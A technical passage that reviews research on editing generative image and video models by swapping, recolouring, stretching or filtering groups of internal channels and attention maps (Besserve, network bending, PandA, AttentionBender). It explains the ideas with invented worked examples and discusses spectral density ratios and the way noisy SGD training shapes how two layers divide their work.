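BEGAN (Boundary Equilibrium GAN) has more layers than the two networks above and produces sharper, larger faces. Besserve and colleagues used a pretrained copy. Swapping a group of channels in one layer had little visible effect, which they attributed to the greater number of layers. They therefore swapped channels from the same cluster in two successive layers, the fifth and sixth.

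A small example shows what the second swap adds. Let layer 5 have a channel A in the group and a channel B outside it. Let layer 6 have P in the group and Q outside it, with

P = A + B and Q = 0.5 × A + B.

Suppose the first face has A = 1 and B = 2, so P = 3 and Q = 2.5. The second face has A = 3 and B = 6, so P = 9 and Q = 7.5. The possible swaps give:

| Swapped channels | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
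| None (first face) | 3 | 2.5 |
| A only | 5 | 3.5 |
| P only | 9 | 2.5 |
| A and P | 9 | 3.5 |

If only A changes, the network recomputes P from the new A and the old B, and P moves only a third of the way to the second face because B still comes from the first face. Overwriting P as well removes B's effect on P. The change to A then matters only through Q, which moves slightly towards the second face and so fits the new P better than it would if P alone had changed.

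Swapping in two layers has a stronger effect, but it also brings in information that the second face's other channels supplied one layer earlier. The value of 9, for instance, includes 6 from the second face's B, although B is not in the group. BEGAN also has skip connections, which carry earlier values past some of the layers, so part of the first face's information can bypass an edit. This may be another reason why a single layer was not enough, but the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

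The training pictures for BEGAN are cropped more tightly than those for the other networks, leaving little room for hair or background. Only one of the three channel groups corresponded to hair and background, and swapping it clearly transferred the hair. Of the other two, one changed the outline of the eyes, mouth and nose, while the other changed the eyelids and the shape of the face. Because both affect the area around the eyes, grouping channels by location is least reliable there.

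To check the quality of the hybrids, Besserve and colleagues computed the FID between sets of 10,000 images. They divided every value by the FID between real photographs and ordinary BEGAN samples, so that comparison has a value of 1 in the table.

| Images | FID to real photographs | FID to ordinary samples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary samples | 1 | 0 |
| Hybrids, first group | 1.022 | 0.036 |
| Hybrids, second group | 1.143 | 0.093 |
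| Hybrids, third group | 1.158 | 0.097 |

By this measure, the hybrids are 1.02 to 1.16 times as far from real photographs as ordinary samples are. Besserve and colleagues conclude that hybridization affects image quality only mildly. That is plausible, but the table is weaker evidence for it than it may seem. An edit that changed nothing would score a perfect 1 and 0, so the first group's low values could mean that its hybrids are excellent or that they differ little from the originals. FID is also a squared distance, and the square root of 0.097 is 0.31, so the third group's hybrids are almost a third as far from ordinary samples as those samples are from real photographs.

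FID can also be the same for good edits and for edits with obvious faults. In *Editing in Style*, Collins, Bala and colleagues (2020) compared their edits of StyleGAN faces with those made by "feature blending", which pastes activation values from one image into the same positions in another. Feature blending produced visibly misaligned faces, for example when the two heads pointed in slightly different directions. Both sets of edits had an FID of 5.4, which is 23% higher than the 4.4 for unedited faces.

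### Hybrids of different kinds of object

Faces are an easy case because the eyes and hair are always in about the same place. Besserve and colleagues also tried BigGAN, which generates pictures of many kinds of object and was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. BigGAN takes a class label, such as "koala", and the latent vector as input. The version they used has 12 blocks of four convolutional layers, and swapping a group in two successive layers of a block was again more effective.

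Some swaps between an ostrich and a cock changed the background but left the bird very similar. In a few hybrids from an earlier block, the bird combined the shapes of both species. Swaps between a koala and a teddy bear gave more varied results. One hybrid was a teddy bear in a tree, and another had a teddy bear's texture and a koala's colour, in front of a plain indoor background that looked like wood. Besserve and colleagues then used such pictures to test image classifiers.

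The teddy bear in a tree comes close to the elephant in a china shop that they originally hoped for. It also suggests that the network represents some information about the object separately from information about its surroundings, at least in the middle blocks.

BigGAN's design complicates that interpretation. Every block receives the latent vector and class label directly, and each has a skip connection around it. After a swap in the seventh block, the remaining five blocks still receive the first image's latent vector and label. These inputs may help restore the first object, so the unswapped channels may not be the only reason it survives.

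Objects in ImageNet photographs tend to be near the centre, roughly as Proposition 3 assumes. The researchers show a selection of successful hybrids but do not report a success rate for BigGAN, so readers cannot tell how often the method fails.

### Regions that move with the object

Influence maps lose most of their information if an object's position varies between pictures. Suppose a channel affects only beds, and each swap changes each of the bed's pixels by 1. If the bed fills the left half of the picture in half of all cases and the right half in the others, the influence map is 0.5 everywhere, the same as for a channel that changes the whole room by 0.5.

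Collins and colleagues avoid this by finding the regions separately in each image. The values of all the channels at each position in a layer form a vector. They cluster these vectors over many StyleGAN images with a version of k-means that compares their direction and ignores their length. In a 32 × 32 layer, the clusters corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth in faces. In bedrooms, they corresponded to beds, pillows and windows, and the bed cluster covered the bed wherever it was in the image.

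A channel's contribution to a cluster is the average of its squared activations over all positions and images, with activations outside the cluster set to zero. Each channel is scaled to a variance of 1, so its contributions to all the clusters add up to 1. An edit of the bed starts with the channel that contributes most to the bed cluster and adds channels in descending order of contribution until the selected channels' contributions to other clusters reach a set limit. The edit then copies the number by which StyleGAN scales each selected channel from one picture to the other, rather than copying the channel's activation map. This number has no position, so the two pictures need not be aligned.

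This worked for bedrooms seen from very different angles, and for cats and cars. Across 50,000 edited faces, changes to the eyes or mouth stayed local, while changes to the nose slightly altered the rest of the face. Some edits, particularly those of windows, did not copy the object accurately. The bedroom edits raised the FID from 2.8 to 4.5, a larger relative increase than for faces.

Moving regions solve the alignment problem, but the measurement is less direct. Influence maps measure a channel's effect on the pixels, whereas its contribution describes only where it is active, and an active channel may have little effect. A person still has to choose the layer and the number of clusters by looking at the results, which Collins and colleagues say takes only minutes. Because a cluster is still a region, all the channels that act on the bed are candidates for the same list, whether they control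 its colour or its shape.

Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues (2022), in *PandA*, separate the place of a feature from its appearance. They also factorize, but they work on the activation maps directly and not on maps of influence. For each image i, they arrange the activations of a layer in a matrix Zᵢ with one row per channel and one column per position, and approximate it by

Zᵢ ≈ A × Λᵢ × Pᵀ.

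Each column of P is a part, a non-negative template of positions like the templates of Besserve and colleagues. Each column of A is an appearance, a mixture of channels. All images share A and P, and Λᵢ gives the amount of each appearance at each part in image i. To edit an image, one changes the amount of one appearance at one part and runs the later layers as usual.

One part can have several appearances, so two properties of the same region no longer have to share a group. Oldfield and colleagues could change a single eye, or remove an object by writing the "background" appearance over it. They found a background appearance in all five generators they studied, including BigGAN and three versions of StyleGAN. In their comparison, preparing the edits took less than a minute, while three earlier methods took three to six hours.

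However, this method edits appearances rather than groups of channels. An appearance can include every channel in the layer, each with its own weight, and the same channel can belong to many appearances. The user must still choose the number of parts and appearances. The factorization can give eye colour and eye opening separate appearances, but it does not guarantee this. It looks for the mixtures that best reproduce the activations, so if the two properties usually vary together in the generated images, a single mixture may reproduce them well enough.

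## Recolouring hair and stretching eyes by editing one group of channels

Swapping channels between two faces gives each channel only values that it takes for some other face. In their 2020 paper on extrapolation, Besserve and colleagues edited the same kind of channel groups to make faces unlike those in the training data, with fluorescent hair or cartoon-like eyes. They used a small VAE trained on the CelebA portraits. The last of its generator's four convolutional layers turns 16 hidden channels into the red, green and blue values of the picture.

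### Pink, green and blue hair

Very few people in CelebA have fluorescent hair, so a classifier trained on these photographs may fail on someone who does. Besserve and colleagues suggest editing a generator to produce the missing examples.

They divided the channels into three groups by their influence maps and picked out the hair channels in the last hidden layer. Changing the sign of every weight connecting these channels to the three colours turned the hair pink. To make the hair green or blue, they also permuted the colours, for example by applying the weights for red to green.

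The arithmetic for one pixel shows how this can work. All the numbers here are invented, and each kernel has a single weight to keep the sums short. Suppose that one hair channel has the value 0.5 at this pixel and that its weights into red, green and blue are −1.2, −0.6 and −0.8. The other channels and the constant together contribute 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The red value is

0.4 + 0.5 × (−1.2) = −0.2,

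and green and blue come to 0 and −0.1. If the display treats negative values as 0, the hair is black. The edits change only the three weights:

| Edit (invented numbers) | Weights into red, green, blue | Resulting red, green, blue | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2, −0.6, −0.8 | −0.2, 0, −0.1 | Black |
| Signs changed | 1.2, 0.6, 0.8 | 1.0, 0.6, 0.7 | Pink |
| Signs changed, largest weight moved to green | 0.6, 1.2, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.9, 0.7 | Pale green |
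| Signs changed, largest weight moved to blue | 0.6, 0.8, 1.2 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 | Pale blue |

On the cheek, the hair channels are close to 0, so changing their weights hardly affects the skin's colour. The haircut stays the same because the earlier layers determine where the hair channels are active, and the edit doesn't change those layers.

Light and dark strands trade places in this example, as in a photographic negative. Where the hair channel is only 0.25, the original colour is (0.1, 0.15, 0.1), slightly lighter than the black strand. After the sign change, it is (0.7, 0.45, 0.5), darker than the neighbouring pink.

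Changing the signs of the weights has the same effect as multiplying the hair channels' activation maps by −1. If the layer ends with a ReLU, these maps never contain negative values in normal operation, so the edit takes the group outside its range and Proposition 2 of the modularity paper no longer guarantees a valid face. The edit probably still works because only one convolution remains, which adds up the channels' contributions, and no hidden channels follow that the unusual values could disrupt.

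The edit also depends on the grouping. If a channel in the hair group also darkened the eyebrows, the edit would turn them pink too, and the paper doesn't measure how often this happens. Besserve and colleagues acknowledge that the recolouring exploits the way images encode colour. A feature's shape has no equivalent of the three colour weights, so they edited the eyes differently.

### Stretching only the eyes

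The eye group spanned several hidden layers, but Besserve and colleagues edited only its channels in the intermediate layer, the second of the four. They stretched those channels' activation maps horizontally by a factor of 1.5 and ran the rest of the network as usual.

Suppose that one row of an eye channel's map has a single peak for each eye:

0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0.

Stretching this row around its centre, with linear interpolation between the old values, gives

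0.33, 1, 0.33, 0, 0, 0, 0.33, 1, 0.33.

Each peak is now wider and lies one step further out. The channels outside the group keep their original maps, so the later layers must fit stretched eyes into a face of normal width. The eye channels in those layers don't need editing, because they compute their values from the stretched maps. In BEGAN, by contrast, a swap in a single layer had little visible effect.

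The resulting faces have disproportionate eyes, which Besserve and colleagues compare to the way illustrators distort characters in cartoons and animated films. When they stretched every channel of the same layer, the eyes mostly kept their size and moved apart. The eye channels received the same stretch both times, so the difference probably comes from the other channels, whose maps seem to affect how the later layers process the eye channels.

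The evidence for the eye edit is one supplementary figure with example faces. They show that in this network the eye channels can take values far from normal while the rest of the face remains recognisable. Besserve and colleagues do not report how much the pixels outside the eyes changed, or how many faces came out badly. They also did not stretch a randomly chosen group of the same size for comparison. A face might stay recognisable when almost any small group is stretched, so to show that this group controls the eyes, they would need to show that stretching it changes different features than stretching other groups does.

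The network is also small, and its training portraits are aligned. The same edit might have a different effect in a larger generator, where many more channels affect the eyes.

### Network bending

At about the same time, Broad, Leymarie and Grierson (2020), in *Network Bending*, developed a general tool for such edits, intended mainly for artists. They inserted image filters between the layers of StyleGAN2, a revised version of StyleGAN. In the notation used earlier, the edited network computes

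image = late(f(early(z))),

where the filter f changes the activation maps of a chosen group and passes the other maps on unchanged.

Broad and colleagues tested this on three networks, one each for generating faces, churches and cats. The face network has 16 layers, from 512 channels with 8 × 8 maps to 32 channels with 1024 × 1024 maps. To find groups, they trained a small convolutional network for each layer on activation maps from 1,000 random images. The small network compresses a map into ten numbers, then predicts which channel produced it. Channels that usually have similar maps are hard to distinguish, and their ten numbers tend to be similar too.

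Broad and colleagues averaged each channel's ten numbers over 1,000 images and applied k-means clustering to the averages. They used five clusters in layers with maps of up to 64 × 64, and three or four in layers with larger maps. A cluster in a 512-channel layer therefore has about 100 channels on average. Their method groups channels that are active in similar patterns, whereas Besserve and colleagues grouped channels by the pixels they change. It also clusters each layer separately, so it does not find groups that span several layers, such as the eye group in the VAE.

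A user can instead cluster the maps of a single image. This could help when the object's position varies between images, because the groups then only have to fit that one image.

The available filters multiply every value by a constant, replace x with 1 − x, or turn every value into 0 or 1 depending on a threshold. Others reflect, shift, rotate or scale the whole map. Two more come from image processing: dilation enlarges the bright areas of a map, and erosion shrinks them. The effects on one face depended on the layer and the cluster:

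| Layer and map size | Edit of one cluster | Effect on the face |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (8 × 8) | Multiply by −1 | All facial features disappear |
| 3 (16 × 16) | Multiply by 5 | The arrangement of the face is deformed |
| 6 (32 × 32) | Set to 0 | The eyes disappear |
| 6 (32 × 32) | Dilate | The nose grows |
| 9 (128 × 128) | Multiply by 5 | Textures and edges are distorted |
| 10 (128 × 128) | Multiply by −1 | Highlights on the face are inverted |
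| 15 (1024 × 1024) | Multiply by 0.1 | The colours fade |

The edit in layer 10 is the same operation as the pink-hair edit, but six more layers follow it. It still produced a recognisable effect, so a sign change can work before the last step.

When the eyes disappeared, the network filled their place with skin. In a longer version of the paper, Broad, Leymarie and Grierson (2021) describe a video artwork, *Disembodied gaze*, that does the reverse by setting every cluster in layer 5 to zero except the one for the eyes. The eyes still appear in full detail, surrounded by a texture that looks like hair and skin. Removing the eye cluster can show that the network needs it to draw eyes. The artwork provides stronger evidence by showing that the later layers can draw them without the other clusters in layer 5.

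Removing a cluster can also fail to show what it does. When Broad and colleagues set one cluster in the church network to zero, only a small piece of roof behind some trees vanished. When they multiplied the same cluster by 5, the trees disappeared and the church gained prominent gables on both sides. They conclude that removing channels is not enough to understand them, because other channels can often have the same effect.

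That conclusion is plausible, but multiplying by 5 may push the cluster's values far outside their normal range. Increasing the factor gradually would be a more convincing test, because it would show whether the trees begin to thin while the values are still within that range.

Broad and colleagues present selected images and no measurements, and they had not yet studied how other people use the tool. This is partly explained by their aim of making images unlike the training data. *Active Divergence with Generative Deep Learning* (Broad, Berns and colleagues, 2021) lists network bending among the methods that do this deliberately. An edit that leaves the generator's range succeeds by this standard, even if the result looks nothing like a photograph. For example, to make the covers of five singles by the band 0171, the filters were applied to randomly selected channels, and the band picked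 its favourites from many results.

In a later variant, the filter is learned. In *Hacking Generative Models with Differentiable Network Bending*, Aldegheri, Rogalska and colleagues (2023) inserted a two-layer convolutional network into a GAN that generates butterflies. They trained only this inserted network, for about three minutes, to make the output match a written description. The butterfly's outline remained visible to varying degrees under the new colours and textures.

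This insert changes all the channels of a layer together, so we can learn little from it about any particular group. It does indicate how much of the image the surrounding layers still determine, since the prompt "French flag" did not produce three vertical stripes even when the insert received the coordinates of each position.

### Bending diffusion models

*Network Bending of Diffusion Models for Audio-Visual Generation* (Dzwonczyk, Cella and Ban, 2024) applies similar filters inside diffusion models to make images that accompany music. Some of the effects are hard to reproduce with ordinary image-editing software.

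A year later, *Explainability-in-Action* (Abuzuraiq and Pasquier, 2025) added such edits to ComfyUI, a program in which users build an image generator from connected boxes. The user attaches a filter to a chosen layer of the U-Net, the network that removes the noise. A U-Net shrinks its activation maps and then enlarges them, so users can edit both coarse and fine layers.

The filter runs at every denoising step. In one example, Abuzuraiq and Pasquier rotated the maps in selected layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 while it generated a portrait in 20 steps. From the second step on, the network received a picture already altered by earlier rotations. The final image therefore combines the filter's direct effect with the network's repeated processing of an altered picture.

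Abuzuraiq and Pasquier also dropped the search for groups. Their filters can act on a whole layer and do not require the user to find meaningful features first, which makes the tool easy to apply to a new model. Trying different layers can give a user a sense of what each one does, but the tool cannot show whether some channels in a layer control the hair and others the eyes.

### From channels to attention maps

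Many newer diffusion models replace the U-Net with a transformer. Instead of sliding kernels, a transformer uses attention, which computes how much information each part of the picture takes from other parts or from the prompt. *AttentionBender* (Cole and Grierson, 2026) edits the attention to the prompt, called cross-attention, in Wan 2.1, a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters and 30 transformer blocks.

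Cross-attention works on small patches of each frame. For every patch, the network computes one weight per word of the prompt (strictly, per token, which may be only part of a word). The weights add up to 1. The patch then receives the sum of the words' value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) × V.

Here Q comes from the patches, K and V come from the prompt, and d is the length of the vectors in K. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights. A word's weights at all patches form a grid called its attention map. For the prompt "white horse galloping in a grassy field", the map for "horse" is brightest where the horse will appear.

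Cole and Grierson shifted, rotated, scaled, flipped or filtered these attention maps, made the weights add up to 1 again, and let the computation continue. Unlike bending a channel, which alters an activation map holding part of the picture's content, this changes only where a word's content goes. For example, moving the map for "horse" leaves the value vector for "horse" unchanged.

They generated 4,560 videos from five prompts with three random seeds each and compared them by eye with unedited versions. Shifting the maps of all the words moved the main subject in the expected direction, but often smeared or broke it. Enlarging the maps by 4% made a ship slightly bigger, while larger factors soon destroyed it. Flipping the maps vertically did not turn the scene upside down, and flower petals stayed above the stem. A horse kept a recognisable eye or mane while its nose began to look like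 a hoof.

Cole and Grierson take this to mean that cross-attention distributes content over the frame, while the value vectors and later layers keep objects looking as they normally do. The flip supports this interpretation, since flipping a map that fully determined the layout should have inverted the scene. However, the value vectors and later layers were not edited, so the experiment cannot show which of them is responsible.

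Editing the map of a single word often changed little, even when the word named the main subject. Cole and Grierson suggest that the text encoder and other layers have already spread the word's meaning more widely. The rescaling of the weights may also contribute. For example, if a patch of grass has a weight of 0.1 for "horse" and 0.9 for "field", and shifting the horse map raises the first weight to 0.8, the two weights add up to 1.7. Rescaling reduces them to 0.47 and 0.53, so "field" still has the larger share.

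Edits in the first three of the ten denoising steps affected the layout more than edits in the last three. Among the groups of blocks that Cole and Grierson tried, those in the middle had the strongest effect. Restricting an edit to any one group still weakened it considerably, so the information from the prompt probably enters at many depths. Cole and Grierson present their findings as observations about one model and give no numerical measure of how well an edit worked.

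A successor, *Real-Time AttentionBender* (Cole, Fiebrink and Grierson, 2026), runs while the video is being generated, at about 15 frames per second. Cole, Fiebrink and Grierson varied the strength of the words "purple tulip" in the prompt "a purple tulip flower", and the flower changed colour while the composition stayed the same. Of these transformer edits, this one is the closest to recolouring the hair in the VAE, but it changes the words' influence and does not locate the hidden values that represent purple.

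To save time, the network stores and reuses information from earlier frames, which can weaken the effect of a new edit. A weak effect may mean that the edited part does little, or that the stored information is preserving the old picture. Cole and colleagues let users clear or disable the storage, but this limits how long the video remains coherent.

The new tool also gives access to the feed-forward layers, which process each patch separately and have 8,960 hidden neurons per block. Tripling the values of different ranges of neurons in the first ten blocks produced different shapes from the same prompt. These neurons resemble the channels of a convolutional network more than attention maps do. But the ranges are made up of consecutive index numbers, and there is no reason to expect neurons with neighbouring numbers to be related. Cole and colleagues have not yet grouped the neurons by their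 activity or effects, though they plan to map what different ranges do.

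## Why the same stretch works in one layer and distorts another

The effect of an edit depends heavily on the layer. When Broad and colleagues rotated every activation map in one layer of their StyleGAN2 face network by 45 degrees, or shrank every map to 0.6 of its size, the resulting pictures differed drastically depending on which layer they edited. One likely reason is that early layers control the arrangement of the face and late layers its texture. In their paper on extrapolation, Besserve and colleagues also propose that training can divide the work between two layers in many ways that produce identical images but respond differently to a stretch.

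### One pair of eyes, many pairs of kernels

In their toy generator of two successive convolutions, the first places two eyes and the second draws their shape. A single row of pixels with invented numbers is enough to show the problem. Let the first kernel be (1, 0, 0, 0, 1), which puts a bright point where each eye belongs, and the second (1, 2, 1), which turns each point into an eye with a bright centre. Together they give

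1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 1.

The eye shape (1, 2, 1) is itself the convolution of (1, 1) with (1, 1). We can therefore move one or both of these factors into the first kernel without changing the picture. Now suppose we stretch the first kernel to twice its width, by moving its values twice as far apart and putting zeros in the gaps, and leave the second kernel as it is:

| First kernel | Second kernel | Each eye after the stretch |
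|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 2, 0, 1 |

The distance between the eyes doubles in all three cases. With the first pair of kernels, the eyes keep their shape. With the second they become wider and flatter, and with the third they break up into separate points. (If the stretch interpolated between the old values, it would fill these gaps, and the third pair would give eyes of about twice the width.)

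The first kernel can also add something that the second removes. Suppose an eye is a single bright pixel and the first kernel is (1, 0.5), which adds a half-bright copy beside it. A second kernel of (1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125, …) cancels the copy exactly, so the normal picture contains only the one bright pixel. After the stretch, the copy is two pixels away, but the second kernel still subtracts it at a distance of one. The row now begins 1, −0.5, 0.75, −0.375, so the eye has dark and bright fringes that are absent from the normal picture.

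### Which stretch is the right one?

The solution set contains every pair of kernels that produces the same images as the real process for every input. All three pairs in the table belong to it, so more training images could not distinguish them.

The extrapolated class of a pair is the set of generators we get by applying each allowed change between its two layers. Here the allowed changes are horizontal stretches. The first pair's class contains generators that draw normal-sized eyes at many distances from each other. The third pair's class contains only generators whose eyes widen in proportion to the distance between them. A learned pair extrapolates correctly if its class matches that of the real process.

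This is less demanding than recovering the real kernels. Doubling every value in the first kernel and halving every value in the second changes both kernels but none of the stretched images. Besserve and colleagues therefore describe their goal as a weaker form of identifiability.

To choose among the solutions, they assume that the steps of a natural process are not tuned to one another. For instance, knowing the positions of the eyes in a portrait should not help us predict the shape of an eye. A pair of layers is generic if the output has the properties we would typically get after changing the first layer at random. The cancelling kernels above are not generic, because the second removes exactly the copy that the first adds, and almost any change to the first would break this cancellation.

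### The spectral density ratio

To measure genericity, the researchers use the Fourier transform, which rewrites a row of pixels as a sum of waves of different frequencies. A convolution multiplies the strength of each wave by a coefficient, and two convolutions in a row multiply it by both of their coefficients. With K₁ and K₂ for the coefficients of the two kernels, the spectral density ratio is

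ratio = average(|K₁|² × |K₂|²) / (average(|K₁|²) × average(|K₂|²)),

where each average runs over all frequencies. A generic pair has a ratio close to 1. The ratio is higher if both kernels strengthen the same frequencies, and lower if one weakens the frequencies that the other strengthens.

Suppose there are four frequencies, and the squared coefficients are (4, 4, 1, 1) for the first kernel and (4, 1, 4, 1) for the second. Their products are (16, 4, 4, 1), which average 6.25. Each kernel's squared coefficients average 2.5, and 2.5 × 2.5 is also 6.25, so the ratio is 1.

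The same products could come from two kernels that both have squared coefficients of (4, 2, 2, 1). The images would be unchanged, but each kernel's average would be 2.25 and the ratio would be 6.25/5.06, or about 1.23.

The denominator is a fair baseline because it equals the average product over every shift of one list against the other. For (4, 4, 1, 1) and (4, 1, 4, 1), the average product is 6.25 at every shift. For two copies of (4, 2, 2, 1), it is 6.25 when the lists are aligned and 4.5, 5 and 4.5 at the other shifts. These four values average 5.06, which is the denominator. The aligned kernels therefore have an unusually high average product for two lists with these values.

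For kernels like those in the eye example, we can compute the ratio without a Fourier transform, because the average of |K|² equals the sum of the squares of the kernel's values if the row of pixels is long enough. The squares of the finished picture's values add up to 12. The first pair in the table has a ratio of 12/(2 × 6) = 1, the second 12/(4 × 2) = 1.5, and the third 12/(12 × 1) = 1. The cancelling kernels have a ratio of 0.6.

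The ratio thus detects the second pair and the cancelling kernels, but not the third pair, which distorts the eyes most. A kernel with a single nonzero value has the same strength at every frequency, so its ratio with any other kernel is 1. The ratio is also 1 for (1, 1, 1, 1) and (16, 4, 4, 1) in the four-frequency example.

*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2021) explains that researchers developed criteria like the spectral ratio for cases in which they can observe both the cause and its effect. If the cause is hidden, a model can satisfy such a criterion with an uninformative cause. For example, the trace condition, a close relative of the spectral ratio, holds automatically when the cause's components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If the real process is generic, a ratio far from 1 is a good reason to reject a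 learned pair, but a ratio of 1 is only weak evidence that the pair is correct.

Gresele and colleagues propose a different requirement, that each hidden source should push the output in a direction perpendicular to the others. They generated 1,000 random ways of mixing two sources and learned a false solution for each. Their measure of departure from the requirement, which is ideally zero, was clearly above zero for all of them. However, each example in this test consisted of two numbers rather than thousands of pixels. The requirement also concerns how each source separately affects the output, so it doesn't directly replace a comparison of two successive layers.

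### How noisy training makes two layers alike

Besserve and colleagues show that stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, can gradually make an initially generic pair of kernels less generic.

A single frequency is enough to derive the effect. Let a and b be the coefficients of the two kernels, so that the network's output is ab, and let c be the target. The loss is (c − ab)². Write e for the error c − ab and λ for the learning rate. One step of gradient descent gives

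new a = a + 2λeb and new b = b + 2λea.

Squaring each produces the same middle term, 4λeab, which disappears when we subtract one square from the other. What remains is

(new a)² − (new b)² = (1 − 4λ²e²) × (a² − b²).

If c is always the same, training soon reaches ab = c. The error is then zero, so a and b stop changing, even if one is much larger than the other. If c varies between examples, no a and b can fit them all. The error keeps returning, and each training step, as long as it is small, brings a² and b² closer together.

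For example, let a = 2, b = 0.5 and the learning rate λ = 0.1, and let the error be either 0.5 or −0.5 at every step. The difference between the squares shrinks by 1% per step, so it halves in about 69 steps. With λ = 0.01, the difference takes about 6,900 steps to halve, because the formula squares λ.

In a linear generator with one channel per layer, this happens separately at each frequency. After enough noisy steps, the lists (4, 4, 1, 1) and (4, 1, 4, 1) both become (4, 2, 2, 1). When two lists are equal, the ratio is 1 plus the list's variance divided by its squared mean, so it exceeds 1 unless all the entries are the same. In the eye example, the first pair's ratio would rise from 1 to about 1.85. Each kernel would then carry part of the eyes' positions and part of their shape, so no stretch in a single layer could move the eyes without also changing their shape.

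Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023) later confirmed the one-dimensional result in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They proved that the difference between the squares decays exponentially, at a rate proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. With one example per batch, their rate agrees with the formula above. When they ran gradient descent with artificial noise of equal strength in every direction, the difference grew, so the pull comes from the particular noise that small batches produce. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also shrinks the difference, so finding two equal layers in a trained network does not prove that noise made them equal.

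*Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that in larger networks, training balances the noise in the two layers rather than the layers themselves. In the paper's two-layer linear network, the layers ended up with equal overall size only when the input data varied equally in all directions.

The same paper derives a possible end state for fully connected linear networks with three or more layers. In that state, the middle layers treat all directions alike, and only the first and last layers shape the signal. The trace condition would hold between a middle layer and the layer before it, so noise would not produce a high ratio there. This doesn't contradict the eye example, because a single-channel convolution cannot mix frequencies as a fully connected layer can. But it suggests that noise may not always make neighbouring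 layers similar.

Nonlinear steps weaken the argument further. With a ReLU between two layers, doubling a channel's incoming weights and constant term while halving its outgoing weights still leaves the image unchanged. But moving individual frequencies from one layer to the other usually changes the image, because the ReLU mixes them. The exact theory for ReLU networks therefore covers only the overall strength of each channel's weights, which affects neither the spectral ratio nor the stretched image. The effect of the stretch depends on how the frequencies are divided between the layers, which the theory describes only approximately at best.

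Some evidence suggests that the approximation can be good. In the 2024 paper, Ziyin and colleagues trained a small network with a tanh nonlinearity to reproduce lists of 40 numbers. After 10,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent, its internal representation agreed well with the linear theory. Training on the full gradient, without the noise, produced a completely different representation. They saw the same pattern with other nonlinearities, including the ReLU. These results support the idea that noise can shape how layers divide their work, although none of the networks generated images.

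The choice of optimizer matters too. Adam, which Broad and colleagues used to train a VAE for sound, divides each weight's step by the recent typical size of its gradient. In the one-frequency example, the gradients for a and b are −2eb and −2ea. Dividing by their typical sizes removes the factors b and a, so two positive coefficients move by about the same amount. This keeps a − b nearly constant, so to a first approximation the pull disappears. Before applying the derivation to a trained generator, we therefore have to check how it was trained.

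### Stretching every map in a face generator

Besserve and colleagues looked for signs of this process in the VAE they had used to edit hair and eyes. This time they stretched all the activation maps of one hidden layer, again by a factor of 1.5.

Stretching the intermediate layer moved the eyes apart but mostly kept their size. This result resembles the first pair of kernels in the table. The intermediate maps seem to contain the positions of the eyes, while the later layers largely determine the size of each eye.

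In the fine layer, closer to the pixels, the same stretch produced artefacts, which were worse after 40,000 further training iterations. A slow drift could explain this. According to Ziyin and colleagues, when the noise is weak, movement that leaves the loss unchanged becomes important only after the network has reached a local minimum. Normal pictures could then look equally good before and after the extra training, even though the network's response to a stretch had worsened.

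The researchers also trained the VAE with a penalty on spectral density ratios that differ from 1, which limited the artefacts. This is the most direct evidence for their account because they deliberately changed the supposed cause. But a network can reduce the penalty by flattening one kernel, as in the third pair, so a smaller penalty does not establish that the layers divide the work as the real process does.

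The decoder's ratios clustered near 1, while the encoder's spread widely. This may be because the decoder works in the same direction as the process that produced the photographs, from causes to pixels, while the encoder works backwards.

The four-frequency example shows how direction can matter. To undo the second kernel, the encoder would need squared coefficients of (0.25, 1, 0.25, 1). Multiplying the image's (16, 4, 4, 1) by these gives (4, 4, 1, 1), which averages 2.5. The two input lists average 6.25 and 0.625, and the product of those averages is about 3.91. The ratio is therefore 2.5/3.91 = 0.64, compared with exactly 1 in the forward direction.

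The decoder result is harder to reconcile with a strong drift. If noise had made the decoder's neighbouring kernels alike, most ratios should be above 1. Ratios near 1 could mean that the drift was weak in most of the network, or that a few unusual kernels cause the artefacts. These ratios could also be left over from the start of training, because random kernels are not tuned to one another and so have ratios close to 1 on average.

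### Other explanations for the artefacts

Besserve and colleagues themselves offer the number of channels as a rival explanation. Later layers usually have fewer channels, so each channel contributes more to the picture and errors in individual channels are less likely to average out. A stretch might then do more damage in the fine layer even if all the layers were generic.

The number of channels could explain why the fine layer does worse than the intermediate one, but not why the same layer became worse with further training, since training doesn't change the number of channels. The drift is a better explanation for that, but longer training may also lead the network to fit finer details, which a stretch could easily disturb. Repeating the stretch at several points during training, with the same data but different levels of gradient noise, would help separate these effects.

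The theory is also hard to apply to the VAE because it deals with two linear layers, whereas the VAE has nonlinear steps and many channels. Suppose one channel adds a dark line beside the eye and another adds a bright line that cancels it. If a stretch moves the two lines by different amounts, both become visible. A ratio computed for one pair of successive kernels may not reflect this, because the cancellation occurs between two parallel channels.

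Across 200 simulations in the toy setting, the penalty improved extrapolation only for a limited time. Its advantage in the face generator might also fade with longer training. Many wrong solutions have a ratio of 1, as the third pair of kernels shows, so a network could satisfy the penalty and still drift towards one of them.

Cole and Grierson regard the different responses of StyleGAN2's layers to whole-layer filters as evidence of a semantic hierarchy, which would make the same rotation or change of scale look different in each layer even without drift. Broad and colleagues did not compare networks trained for different lengths of time, so either a hierarchy or drift could explain their results.

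Engineers can also design the layers to respond consistently instead of relying on training. In StyleGAN3, the successor to StyleGAN2, shifting the internal maps shifts the picture in the same way, and another version does this for rotations. Broad and colleagues report that its developers used inserted filters, like those of network bending, to design and evaluate it. The architecture guarantees a consistent response to these movements by restricting what the layers can compute. The guarantee does not cover horizontal stretches, which change the width of features as well as their position.

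## Switching objects on and off in generated scenes

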